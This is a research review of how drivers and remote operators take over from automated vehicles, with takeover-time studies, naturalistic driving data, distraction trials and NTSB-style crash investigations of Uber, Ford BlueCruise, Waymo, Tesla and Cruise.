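Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles to find out how much time drivers should get to take over. In the experiments they tabulate, researchers suggested time budgets of 5 to 15 seconds. These researchers tested different people at different speeds and had different goals. Wan and Wu, for example, wanted takeovers to be efficient as well as safe and found 10 seconds acceptable. Yin and Pan reported that older drivers preferred 45 seconds over 15.

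In eight of the eleven experiments in the table, the researchers suggested the longest time budget they had tried or an even longer one. More time seems to have helped, but this pattern can't show where the benefit ends.

Liang and colleagues divide the budget into two parts:

time budget = takeover time + takeover buffer

The buffer is the time left to deal with the hazard after the driver's first deliberate input. Calculations based on ten of the experiments give an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds and a buffer of 6.00 seconds, for a total of 8.65 seconds.

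They also propose that takeover results follow an upside-down U as warning time increases. More time helps at first, but a very early request may seem like a false alarm, and the driver may ignore it. The curve is sketched rather than fitted to data, and the evidence is much stronger for its rising half than for its falling half. The falling half depends partly on counting inefficiency and annoyance as bad results, so a regulator concerned only with crashes might choose a longer warning time than a carmaker would.

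An adaptive system would estimate how much time each driver needs to take over and set the time budget accordingly. In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), Liang, Calvert and van Lint tested 57 drivers in nine simulated takeovers each, at 100 km/h. They kept the budget at seven seconds and varied the traffic and the difficulty of a memory task.

No drivers crashed. In denser traffic, drivers braked harder and came closer to a collision. A harder memory task also brought them closer to a collision but did not significantly change how hard they braked or steered.

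Drivers did best when they took over with five to six seconds of the time budget left. Because the budget never changed, the drivers with the most time left were those who took over within a second or two. They may have done well because they were alert and skilled rather than because they had more time. An experiment would have to vary the budget to separate these explanations.

The researchers also asked the drivers how much more or less time they would have liked, and used the answers to write a rule for setting the time budget. The car predicts the takeover time and adds 6.35 seconds if the prediction is three seconds or less, or 5.30 seconds if it is longer. A prediction of 3.0 seconds gives a budget of 9.35 seconds, but 3.1 gives only 8.40, so a driver expected to be slightly slower gets almost a second less.

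This rule came closer to the time drivers wanted than a fixed seven seconds did, with an average error 13% lower. But drivers generally wanted more than seven seconds, so a fixed nine might have done as well. No participant drove with the adaptive time budget, so the experiment didn't test whether it prevents crashes. A real car would also have to detect the problem early enough to give drivers the extra time.

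### Reacting and understanding

A driver can have both hands on the wheel before understanding why the car issued a takeover request. In their review, Liang and colleagues cite evidence that drivers take about the same time to get physically ready in different situations, which suggests that getting ready is mostly a reflex. They therefore measure takeover time up to the driver's first deliberate input.

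Even a deliberate input doesn't prove that the driver understands the scene. In Gold and colleagues' experiment, only a minority of the drivers who changed lanes looked over their shoulder first. The others were safe because the researchers had left the middle lane empty, but on a real road they could have hit a car in their blind spot.

Drivers take longer to recover their visual attention than to put their hands back on the wheel. In *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues (2026) cite an on-road study in which drivers needed at least 15 seconds before they watched the road ahead as much as in normal manual driving. At 130 km/h, a car travels more than 500 metres in that time.

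In one experiment, eight Dutch driving assessors sat in the back of a car with a dummy steering wheel and a live view of the road, while a hidden driver in the front drove through real traffic jams. The assessors wanted to know the reason for each takeover request, and they generally kept watching the traffic even though they didn't have to. The experiment is weak evidence of how well people drive after a takeover, because the assessors couldn't steer the car and eight experts on a short ride are unlikely to behave like ordinary commuters.

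The time a driver needs to deal with a hazard also depends on the type of hazard. In *When Context Dominates*, Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (2026) tested 38 drivers in a simulator with a pedestrian who walked into the road and with a crashed or stopped vehicle. Drivers took about 15.1 seconds to get clear of the pedestrian and 8.6 seconds to get clear of the vehicle. These times were measured from the driver's first input, so they are not takeover times.

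The difference is plausible, since a wreck stays where it is, while a pedestrian may stop or turn back. But participants seem to have faced the pedestrian first, so practice may explain part of the difference. The simulator also recorded the car's movements only once a second, which is too infrequent to study brief braking.

Neither a conversation nor a spoken memory task made a significant difference to these times. Drivers rated the drives with the memory task as less mentally demanding than those with no task. Azimi and colleagues suggest that passively watching automation is itself a strain, and that a light task might keep drivers readier to take over. This doesn't support letting drivers read or watch films, because both tasks left their eyes free for the road.

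### Drivers who saw the obstacle and hit it

At Level 2, the car may not issue a takeover request, so the driver has to decide when to act. Victor, Tivesten and colleagues studied this on a test track in *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018). Participants supervised a highly reliable system for about half an hour. The vehicle ahead then moved aside to reveal a stationary car or a rubbish bag, which the driver had to avoid.

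*How do we know the driver is in the loop*, a presentation by one of the researchers (Ljung Aust, 2020), reports that 21 of 76 drivers (28%) crashed even though they were looking at the obstacle. Victor and colleagues conclude that drivers must understand that they need to act, and that having their eyes on the threat or their hands on the wheel is not enough.

The mistake is understandable, because after half an hour in which the car has handled everything, a driver has good reason to expect it to handle the next obstacle too. But at 70 km/h, the car travels 19 metres for every second the driver waits to see whether it will brake, and braking hard to a stop takes only about 24 metres.

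In this experiment, drivers caught 72% of the system's failures. Most people would probably do better with such an obvious obstacle if they were driving themselves. The figure on the road could be higher, because participants on a test track may assume that nobody would let them come to harm, which could make them less likely to intervene. It could also be lower, because participants had been supervising for only half an hour, while an owner may build up trust over months of uneventful driving.

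Researchers from the same group later developed an eye-tracking algorithm to identify drivers who are not engaged enough. In *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction*, Tivesten, Victor and colleagues suggest that the car could respond by limiting the assistance or turning it off. The drivers who crashed were looking at the obstacle, but their eye movements earlier in the drive may reveal more than where they looked at the last moment. Turning the assistance off would need care, because it hands the driving to a driver the algorithm has just flagged as inattentive.

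The evidence on hands-free assistance is less clear. *Driver Attentiveness to the Driving Task During ADAS Use* (Carsten, Perrier and Jamson, 2023), a review for the British transport department, concluded that people pay less attention with assisted steering and speed control than in manual driving, and less still when they can take their hands off the wheel. The German industry comparison found no such drop in attention with hands-free systems that monitored the driver's gaze. Carsten and colleagues also doubt that current monitoring detects inattention reliably and that North American findings apply to British drivers. Looking at the road more would not solve the problem seen on Volvo's test track.

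### What simulators cannot show

Participants may feel less urgency in a simulator than on a road because they can't get hurt. Only five of the 129 studies in Zhang and colleagues' analysis used a real car. Bazilinskyy and colleagues cite an on-road experiment in which drivers responded faster than in simulators. Comparisons between conditions may apply to real driving better than the response times themselves. For instance, if holding a tablet slows people down in a simulator, it probably does so on the road too, though perhaps by a different amount.

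Simulator participants also know that they will probably have to take over. In Liang and colleagues' experiment, each takeover request came after 30 to 60 seconds of automated driving, whereas a commuter might travel for weeks without a difficult request. A session of an hour or two also can't easily reproduce the effects of fatigue, alcohol or skills that fade over months.

The experiments are also too small to measure rare failures. Liang and colleagues' 57 drivers completed 513 takeovers without a crash. Even if those takeovers were independent, the result would be compatible with a crash rate of about one in 170 takeovers. At that rate, a commuter who receives one takeover request every working day would average more than one crash a year.

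### Remote drivers

Most takeover experiments have studied drivers inside the vehicle, and far fewer have taken comparable measurements of remote drivers. Bogg and Birrell studied the related question of how many vehicles one person can supervise, but their work doesn't show how quickly a remote driver can take control of a moving van.

Takeover times measured in the driver's seat probably underestimate how long a remote driver would need. If a remote driver also took 2.7 seconds, half a second of data delay would bring the total to 3.2 seconds. At 40 km/h, the van would travel 36 metres before it responded. The remote driver may also have been helping a different vehicle a moment earlier, and would first need to work out where the van was and what was around it.

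A simulator should represent remote driving better than ordinary driving, because a remote driver also sits in a safe room and looks at screens, without feeling the vehicle brake or turn. Researchers could therefore repeat the standard experiment with a realistic data delay and compare operators who had been watching the vehicle with operators who had just switched to it.

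## Recordings of takeovers on ordinary roads

Drivers using partial automation on ordinary roads usually decide for themselves when to take over, whereas in an experiment the researcher decides. Their reasons are often routine, such as an approaching turn. Most of these takeovers happen without a takeover request, so researchers can't measure a takeover time, but they can record what the driver and the car did just before and after the system switched off.

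Wang and Zhou assembled 16,446 recordings of takeovers from 364 drivers for *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026). They made some around Tampa, Florida, and volunteers contributed the rest. The cars carried openpilot, open-source driver-assistance software that owners can add to an existing car. In about a third of the clips, openpilot was driving. In the others, it only logged data while the factory system drove. Each clip covers the ten seconds before and after disengagement, the moment the system switches off, with video of the road and data on speed, pedals, steering and the vehicle ahead.

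The researchers sorted the clips by what the driver was doing.

| Situation at the takeover | Clips | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Turning | 4,192 | 25% |
| Changing lanes or merging | 2,581 | 16% |
| Stopping for a traffic light or sign | 3,090 | 19% |
| Staying in lane or following another vehicle | 6,329 | 38% |
| Unusual or unclear | 254 | 2% |

Three in five takeovers were therefore part of a turn, a lane change or a stop, and should not be counted as signs of danger. Wang and Zhou excluded them and analysed 6,206 takeovers in which the car stayed in its lane or followed another vehicle. The sorting was not exact. When team members relabelled 325 clips without seeing the original labels, their labels matched the originals 79% of the time.

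### Which comes first, the driver's action or the disengagement

In 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver began to act before the system disengaged. The median lead was only 0.08 seconds, which suggests that drivers did not have to fight the system for control. A car at 110 km/h covers 2.4 metres in that time.

The order also depends on the car's design. Pressing the brake commonly switches the system off, in which case the press comes before the switch-off. A driver who cancels with a button might not touch the brake until the system is off. Wang and Zhou left the accelerator out of this measurement because pressing it switches off some systems but only overrides others.

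### How the danger can grow after a handover

Time-to-collision is the time until a car would hit the vehicle ahead if neither changed speed. In 2,031 of the takeovers, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead at disengagement. In 78.5% of these, the lowest time-to-collision was lower in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. The share was 78.4% in the 994 cases where the car followed the same vehicle throughout, so a change of vehicle ahead doesn't explain the result.

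Suppose a car travelling at 108 km/h is 40 metres behind a van travelling at a steady 72 km/h. The car is closing at 10 metres per second, so the time-to-collision is four seconds. The driver takes over and brakes, and the deceleration increases by 2 m/s² every second until it reaches 4 m/s².

| Time since handover | Braking | Gap | Closing speed | Time-to-collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0 m/s² | 40.0 m | 10.0 m/s | 4.0 s |
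| 0.5 s | 1.0 m/s² | 35.0 m | 9.8 m/s | 3.6 s |
| 1.25 s | 2.5 m/s² | 28.2 m | 8.4 m/s | 3.3 s |
| 2 s | 4.0 m/s² | 22.7 m | 6.0 m/s | 3.8 s |
| 3 s | 4.0 m/s² | 18.7 m | 2.0 m/s | 9.3 s |

The driver reacts at once and brakes sensibly, yet the time-to-collision falls for more than a second. With no braking, it would fall by one second every second. It starts to rise only when

braking > closing speed² ÷ gap

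if the vehicle ahead keeps a steady speed. At the handover, the right-hand side is 10² ÷ 40, or 2.5 m/s², and it barely changes over the next second. The driver's braking reaches that level after about 1.25 seconds. The gap keeps shrinking after that, but the closing speed falls faster.

In Wang and Zhou's recordings of takeovers with braking, the average time-to-collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after disengagement. Individual drivers reached their own low points earlier or later, and the 1.2 seconds is not a reaction time.

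Most of these takeovers were not near misses. Across the analysed takeovers with a usable reading, the median lowest time-to-collision fell from 12.8 seconds before disengagement to 8.7 seconds after it. The researchers also reviewed 749 of the more worrying cases, selected for signs such as hard braking or a very short time-to-collision. In 323 of them, the car was closing rapidly on a vehicle in its path, and in 40% of those, time-to-collision dropped below two seconds after the takeover.

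In 97 of the 323 cases, the vehicle ahead was visible on the video but missing, late or wrong in the car's logged data. Some of these drivers may have braked for something the system had not properly detected, which is the kind of error a human override is supposed to catch. The logs can't confirm this because they don't include a factory system's internal choice of which vehicle to follow.

### Why the takeover may not be to blame

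If nobody had braked in the example, the car would have hit the van after four seconds, and the time-to-collision halfway through would have been two seconds. The driver prevented a crash, yet the takeover would still count towards the 78.5%. Drivers tend to take over when a situation is already getting worse, so a more dangerous situation afterwards does not show that the takeover caused it. In the recordings, the average time-to-collision was falling before the system disengaged.

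Wang and Zhou looked for what prompts drivers to step in. They first fitted a formula to the way drivers braked after 822 takeovers:

braking = 3.21 × speed^0.74 × gap^−0.22 × looming

Looming is the closing speed divided by the gap, or one divided by the time-to-collision. The formula predicts that drivers brake harder when the gap is closing quickly relative to its size, and harder still at high speed. For the car in the example, it predicts a deceleration of about 4.4 m/s², after a delay of roughly a third of a second that includes the car's own response.

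The researchers then simulated how this average driver would have handled the approach while the system was still on. Drivers were more likely to take over when the real car was closing faster than the simulated one. An excess of 0.01 per second, about the difference between times-to-collision of 5 and 4.76 seconds, raised the odds of disengagement in the next quarter-second by about 20%. This fits the idea that drivers step in when the system brakes later than they would have. But the measure hardly improved predictions of when drivers would take over, so late braking explains at most a small part of their decisions.

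The recordings can't show that the takeovers helped, either, because they don't show what would have happened if the driver had left the system on. It might have braked just as hard a moment later. Comparing these approaches with ones where the driver didn't intervene wouldn't answer the question, because drivers presumably leave the system on when they expect it to work.

The firmer conclusion is that a takeover does not end the danger as soon as the system switches off. Wang and Zhou suggest that crash-avoidance systems should keep assessing the approach while the driver's braking builds up.

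The drivers who install openpilot and share their data are also probably more interested in driving automation than most, and may know its weak points better. A second collection, *BATON* (2026), covers 173 drivers and 204.9 hours of driving. It includes handovers to the system as well as takeovers from it, which could help researchers study how drivers choose between driving themselves and using the system.

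### Attention over the first month

Drivers need to be watching the road to choose a good moment to take over. In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) followed 14 people with no experience of partial automation through a month with a Tesla Model 3. At the time, Tesla's Autopilot judged attention by whether the driver moved the steering wheel slightly. If it detected no movement, it showed an icon and a flashing blue light. If the driver still didn't move the wheel, it added a tone after up to 15 seconds, and eventually slowed the car and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

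Drivers received 26% more first reminders per 1,000 miles in the fourth week than in the first, while the rate of escalated warnings fell by 64%. The share of time they spent with no hands on the wheel around the first reminders rose by 33 percentage points. They had apparently learned how long they could do something else before the warning escalated.

The reminders were a poor measure of attention. About half came while the driver had at least one hand on the wheel, because a resting hand may not turn the wheel enough to register. In 126 cases, drivers stopped the reminder with a knee or another part of the body.

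It is hard to tell whether this learning made the drivers more dangerous. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, notes in *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) that long lapses of attention carry more crash risk than short ones. But if short lapses are frequent enough, the moments of attention between them may do little to prevent a crash.

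For *Rinse and repeat* (2024), Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues lent Volvos to 29 drivers for four weeks. The cars had Pilot Assist, which steers and controls speed but requires hands on the wheel. The table shows how much of their motorway time drivers spent on distractions that needed their eyes and hands, such as phones, food and grooming.

| Group | Manual, weeks 1–2 | Manual, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | Hours of Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
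|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 12.1% | 16.8% | 5.7% | 18.8% | 1.0 |
| B (10 drivers) | 12.8% | 9.6% | 7.4% | 24.7% | 0.6 |
| C (9 drivers) | 15.2% | 18.7% | 31.8% | 33.7% | 7.9 |

In groups A and B, distraction with Pilot Assist more than tripled. The last column is a reason for caution, because Group B's 24.7% comes from about 36 minutes of driving split among ten people, or about nine minutes of distraction. One or two people eating while driving could account for much of that.

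Group C used Pilot Assist far more, and its drivers were distracted about a third of the time from the start. They also had newer software, and their training emphasised the system's benefits. The study is stronger evidence that distraction with Pilot Assist can be very common than that it grows steadily with experience.

### Does the automation cause the distraction?

Drivers tend to switch automation on when the road is easy, which is also when they are most tempted to pick up a phone. A simple comparison with manual driving would therefore make automation appear to cause distraction that the easy road had encouraged.

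Cooper, Crabtree and colleagues (2023), in *Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation*, avoided this problem by telling 30 commuters not to use automation on one randomly chosen day each week. They recorded the commuters for six to eight weeks. Drivers sent more text messages with automation than when they had chosen to drive manually, but not significantly more than on the days when they had to drive manually. Phone use rose over the weeks whether automation was on or not.

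This weakens the claim that partial automation makes drivers use their phones more. Some of the increase in other trials may come from drivers getting used to a borrowed car or to the cameras in it. Texting was unusually rare in the first week of this study, perhaps because drivers knew that someone would watch the video. However, system warnings became more frequent over the weeks, much as the first reminders did in the Tesla trial, so drivers seem to supervise less closely as they gain experience.

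None of these trials was long enough to measure crashes. Researchers at an SAE International (2022) meeting gave a reference rate of one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles, and the Tesla drivers covered only about 12,000 miles with Autopilot on. Super Cruise, General Motors' hands-free system, had no automatic crash notifications even in 1.7 million miles, and neither did the motorway driving used for comparison. Fatal crashes do happen under partial automation, but too rarely for a trial with a few dozen volunteers to capture.

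All these studies also concern partial automation, where a distracted driver is breaking the rules. At Level 3, the fallback user is allowed to look away, so the useful measurement would be how well the user resumes driving after a real takeover request.

### Google's employee trials

Google had considered selling a motorway system that relied on the driver to take over. In autumn 2012, it lent automated Lexus cars to employees outside the project for the motorway part of their commutes. Waymo's *Why we're aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015) reports that the volunteers signed forms promising to pay attention all the time and be ready to take over at any moment. They also knew that cameras were filming them.

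The volunteers liked the cars, and within weeks some had stopped paying attention. One turned around at 65 mph (105 km/h) to search the back seat for a laptop he could use to charge his phone. Waymo's chief executive, John Krafcik, later told reporters that the videos also showed people napping and putting on makeup at up to 56 mph, according to Arab News' *Google ditched autopilot driving feature after test user napped behind wheel* (2017).

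Google considered ways to keep drivers engaged, but decided to build cars that needed no human intervention. Its account cites research in which some drivers took up to 17 seconds to respond to an alert and take control. At 65 mph, a car travels almost 500 metres in that time. The trials were one reason for the decision, and the company also wanted to serve people who can't drive.

Google's account of the trials is anecdotal, and the company was explaining its own strategy. The account doesn't include how many drivers stopped paying attention, how often they did so, or any comparison with their ordinary driving. The trials are still informative because the volunteers had unusually strong reasons to behave. They were employees who had signed a promise and knew their employer was filming them. Some fell asleep anyway, so a carmaker can't expect a warning in the owner's manual to keep its customers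 alert.

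## Crash investigations and incident reports

Most evidence about how overrides fail in fatal crashes comes from crash investigations. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructs selected crashes, determines a probable cause and makes recommendations. The recommendations are not binding, as Koopman explains in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*. NHTSA, the regulator, can investigate defects that lead to recalls, and it requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving.

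### The Tempe crash of 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian known to have died in a collision with a self-driving test car. A safety driver was behind the wheel. In its 2019 report, the NTSB reconstructed what the driver and the software did.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
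| 5.6 s before impact | The sensors detect Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| Over the next four seconds | The software keeps changing its classification, discards her earlier movement each time, and fails to predict that she will cross the car's path |
| 1.2 s before | The software recognises the danger and starts a one-second pause before reacting |
| 0.2 s before | The car sounds an alert and begins to slow down |
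| 0.02 s before | The safety driver takes the steering wheel |
| 0.7 s after | The safety driver brakes |

Uber's engineers had added the pause so that the car wouldn't brake hard for false alarms. When its own software was driving, Uber also disabled the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car. If the software misjudged a hazard, the safety driver was the only protection left. She had been streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the impact.

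The car was travelling at about 43 mph (69 km/h), so it covered more than 100 metres after the first detection. A driver who took 1.5 seconds to react and braked at 7 m/s² would have stopped in about 55 metres. Darkness would have reduced that margin, but the NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least hit her more slowly.

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the driver's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its drivers. A few months before the crash, the company had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one.

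Uber stopped testing on public roads after the crash. When it resumed in December 2018, it put two employees in each car, left Volvo's emergency braking on and removed the one-second pause. In 2023 the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

### The BlueCruise crashes of 2024

BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 system, lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on mapped motorways while a camera checks where they are looking. In early 2024, two Mustang Mach-Es using it hit stationary vehicles at night, eight days apart, and three people died. According to the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), neither the drivers nor the cars braked or steered before impact.

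The first crash happened in San Antonio, Texas, on 24 February. The Ford was travelling at 74.7 mph (120 km/h) in the centre lane of a motorway with a 70 mph limit when it hit a Honda stopped in the same lane, killing the Honda's driver. His blood alcohol was about four times the Texas legal limit for driving, which may be why he had stopped there.

The Ford's driver was following navigation directions to a charging station. The monitoring system alerted him to look at the road 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash. In the last five seconds, during which the car covered 167 metres, he looked ahead for at most 0.4 seconds in total and mostly watched the console screen.

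The system still rated him as attentive. It issued a warning only after a driver had looked away for five continuous seconds, and a glance at the road as short as 0.2 seconds reset the timer. A driver who repeatedly looked away for 4.9 seconds and glanced up for 0.2 would therefore never get a warning, despite having their eyes off the road 96% of the time. At the Ford's speed, the car would travel 164 metres each time the driver looked away.

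The car was also poorly equipped to stop by itself. Above 65 mph, Ford's adaptive cruise control doesn't slow down for vehicles its sensors have never detected moving. Ford designed it this way because software is more likely to mistake a sign or a bridge for a car at long range, and braking unnecessarily is dangerous in fast traffic. The owner's manual doesn't mention the 65 mph threshold. Automatic emergency braking was switched on but never activated, and Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect current systems to respond in such conditions.

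As in Tempe, the person in the driver's seat was the last safeguard against a crash, but the Ford's driver was a customer who may not have known he had that role. Even an attentive driver had little margin to avoid the Honda. A woman driving a Chevrolet ahead of the Ford, without cruise control, narrowly missed the Honda by changing lanes faster than usual.

The second crash happened at 3:16 a.m. on 3 March in a motorway work zone in Philadelphia. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. The Ford hit the Elantra at 72.4 mph (117 km/h), and both men died. The Ford had about 2.6 times the kinetic energy it would have had at the 45 mph speed limit.

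The NTSB found that alcohol had impaired the Ford's driver, that cannabis may have worsened her impairment, and that she was probably using her phone. BlueCruise doesn't monitor drivers for impairment. It also couldn't distinguish between looking at the road and looking at a phone in front of it, so she could have used her phone there without triggering an alert.

A driver ahead of her had swerved round the stopped cars but lost control and hit the barriers. She was unhurt. At motorway speed, a driver who acts early enough to miss an obstacle can still crash.

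The NTSB cited overreliance on BlueCruise in its probable cause for both crashes. In San Antonio, it also cited the car's failure to detect and respond to the Honda. In Philadelphia, it also cited the driver's speed and Ford's failure to integrate its speed-limiting feature properly with BlueCruise. Drivers could use BlueCruise without that feature, or set the feature to allow up to 20 mph above the posted limit. A work zone alone didn't prevent hands-free driving.

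### What the NTSB wants changed

In letters dated 14 April 2026, the NTSB (2026) made six new recommendations.

| Number | Addressed to | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| H-26-1 | US Department of Transportation | Issue guidelines for Level 2 systems, including maximum speeds based on what each system can handle |
| H-26-2 | NHTSA | Require new cars with Level 2 systems to notify the manufacturer of reportable crashes |
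| H-26-3 | NHTSA | Require these cars to record driver alerts, system faults and whether the automation was available |
| H-26-4 | NHTSA | Require driver monitoring that detects repeated short distractions and phones held in the line of sight |
| H-26-5 | Ford | Make the same improvements to driver monitoring in its new cars |
| H-26-6 | Ford | Keep emergency braking on during BlueCruise and limit how far drivers can exceed the speed limit |

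Warnings about accumulated glances away from the road might well have prevented the San Antonio crash, because the driver's attention had been poor for at least half a minute. They would probably have done less in Philadelphia, since a drunk driver may respond badly to any warning. The NTSB therefore repeated an earlier recommendation that all new cars detect alcohol impairment and prevent or limit driving.

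Maximum speeds would address Ford's trade-off between missed obstacles and false alarms. If a system can't safely brake for stationary vehicles above 65 mph, a designer could limit hands-free driving to 65 mph. In San Antonio, this limit would have given the cruise control a chance to respond, but the sensors would still have had to identify the Honda. Drivers might dislike driving slower than surrounding traffic, and some would presumably switch the system off.

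The recommendations to Ford cover only its new vehicles, so cars already on the road would keep the same monitoring timer unless Ford chose to update it. Government action may also be slow. In the same letters, the NTSB closed three 2017 recommendations about recording and reporting automation data, rating the response to each unacceptable. Koopman observes that NHTSA has not responded satisfactorily to many of the board's recommendations.

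### A wrong answer in Austin

On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo approached a school bus that was picking up children in Austin, Texas. The bus was on the other side of an undivided road, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. Texas law required traffic in both directions to stop. This account follows the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

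The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars travelling in the same direction as the bus then passed it. The Waymo sent a question to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed the bus before an assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo then passed the bus with its stop arms still out, and the car behind followed. Nobody was hurt.

In the earlier model's terms, this was a mistaken intervention. The car had already done the right thing, and would have stayed safe if the assistant had answered "Yes" or taken longer to reply. The incident also supports Koopman's view that such assistants are effectively drivers, since this one's answer determined whether the car obeyed the law.

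The wrong "No" sent an empty car past a bus while children were boarding, a far worse outcome than the minute or so of delay a wrong "Yes" would have caused. A system could therefore require stronger evidence before accepting "No", such as agreement from a second assistant, or refuse to proceed while its cameras still detect flashing red lights. Either safeguard would cause more needless waiting, particularly if the software often mistakes other vehicles for school buses.

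The NTSB has not explained why the assistant answered "No". The assistant may have seen unclear video, misread the question, or inferred from the passing cars that the signals were off. Depending on the cause, the fix could be better cameras, clearer questions or more training. The board had apparently published nothing further by early December. Koopman expected its final report to take 12 to 24 months.

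Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (NHTSA, 2025) describes a fault in software released in August 2025. Waymo had designed its cars not to obstruct buses and other priority vehicles. After the update, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as an obstruction to the bus, and the car drove on. Waymo installed a fix in all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November.

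The fix addressed only one of at least two causes of a Waymo passing a school bus. It could not have prevented another, a wrong answer that a person gave two months later.

The Austin school district wanted a simpler override and asked Waymo to stop running its cars while children were travelling to and from school. NHTSA noted the request in an email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), and asked whether the company would comply. According to Koopman, Waymo refused. The district could report violations but had no power to keep the cars off the road.

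On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked. *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (Chen, 2026) quotes the agency as finding that most of the incidents happened after the remedy date. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo says its cars have improved and have received no citations since March 2026. If many of the later incidents followed wrong answers from remote assistants, Waymo will need to change its remote assistance as well as its software.

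### Tesla's remote drivers

Tesla's remote staff sometimes drive its robotaxis, and by autumn 2026 the company had reported to NHTSA five collisions that happened while they were driving. The table combines details from Alvarez (2026), *Tesla's Robotaxi crashes in Austin from July 2025 to March 2026*, which reproduces the first 17 crash reports; Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026); and UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control*.

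| Date | City | Speed | What the car hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Austin | 8 mph | A metal fence, after climbing the kerb |
| January 2026 | Austin | 9 mph | A barricade at a construction site |
| May 2026 | Houston | 2 mph | A tree stump hidden on a grassy slope |
| August 2026 | Dallas | 0.4 mph | A parked SUV |
| August 2026 | Austin | 1 mph | A rubbish skip in an alley |

Tesla reported only property damage in the four collisions from January 2026 onwards. All four happened below the 10 mph limit that the company says it sets for remote driving, which probably limited the damage. In the first two cases, a safety monitor was in the car and had asked for remote help.

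Delay in the video link can explain little of the slowest crashes. With a delay of 0.3 seconds, the car in Dallas would have been only 5 centimetres farther forward than it appeared on the screen. At 9 mph, the same delay would make a difference of 1.2 metres. In the tightest spaces, the operators may have had more trouble seeing or judging the gap beside the car. The stump in Houston was hidden, according to Tesla.

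Remote drivers also tend to get the hardest manoeuvres, because they usually take over once the software is stuck. But Alvarez classifies seven of the first 17 reports as contacts made by the ADS itself, including one in which a car reversed into a wooden pole at 1 mph after reaching a blocked alley.

Waymo has built a much more restricted tool for moving a stuck car. Electrek reports that specially trained staff can prompt the vehicle to move forward at 2 mph with the steering at a fixed angle, and that Waymo told a senator in February 2026 that it had never used the tool outside training. These restrictions limit what a mistaken operator can do, but they could leave the car stuck if getting out requires a turn the tool doesn't allow.

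The evidence about Tesla's crashes comes from the company, with no independent reconstruction like those of the Tempe and BlueCruise crashes. Tesla withheld the crash narratives from the public until May 2026, and the coded data can mislead. For example, Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, a copy of the January record, lists the driver or operator type as "None", although the narrative describes a remote operator taking control.

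Tesla first used the code for a remote operator in its report on the Houston crash, and again for both August crashes. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a blog critical of the company, adds that Tesla reported its automated system as engaged in all five crashes. A researcher relying only on the coded fields would therefore miss two remote-driving crashes and might blame the software for all five.

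### The Cruise crash of 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked but ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, which is normally a sensible way to reach a minimal risk condition, but the woman was still underneath. The car dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7 mph before it stopped again. She survived with serious injuries.

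The software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. Pulling over after a minor side impact gets a car out of traffic, but this car had a person underneath it, and the only safe action was to stay still. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and changed the software so that they would stay in place in such cases.

A remote override would probably have come too late. If the car sped up steadily to 7 mph and then slowed down at the same rate, it would have covered the 6 metres in about four seconds. In that time, somebody would have had to open the video, realise that the woman was under the car and send a stop command. A better safeguard is to require a person's approval before the vehicle moves after a serious collision. Waiting has its own risk, because the car may be stopped in fast traffic, as the chain-reaction crash behind a stopped Waymo in Denver illustrates.

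California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, partly because the state's motor vehicle department said the company had not fully disclosed the dragging. In 2024 Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

### What a single case can prove

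One well-documented crash can prove that a mechanism exists. BlueCruise's design let a 0.2-second glance reset its monitoring timer, whoever was driving, so investigators don't need many crashes to recommend changing it. Similarly, the exchange in Austin shows that an assistant's wrong answer can send a correctly stopped car past a school bus.

A driver's state of mind is harder to prove. The NTSB attributed the San Antonio crash partly to overreliance on automation, but it never interviewed the driver, whose lawyer declined. The driver told Ford that he had definitely been paying attention. The gaze data contradict this, but they don't establish why he felt safe looking where he did.

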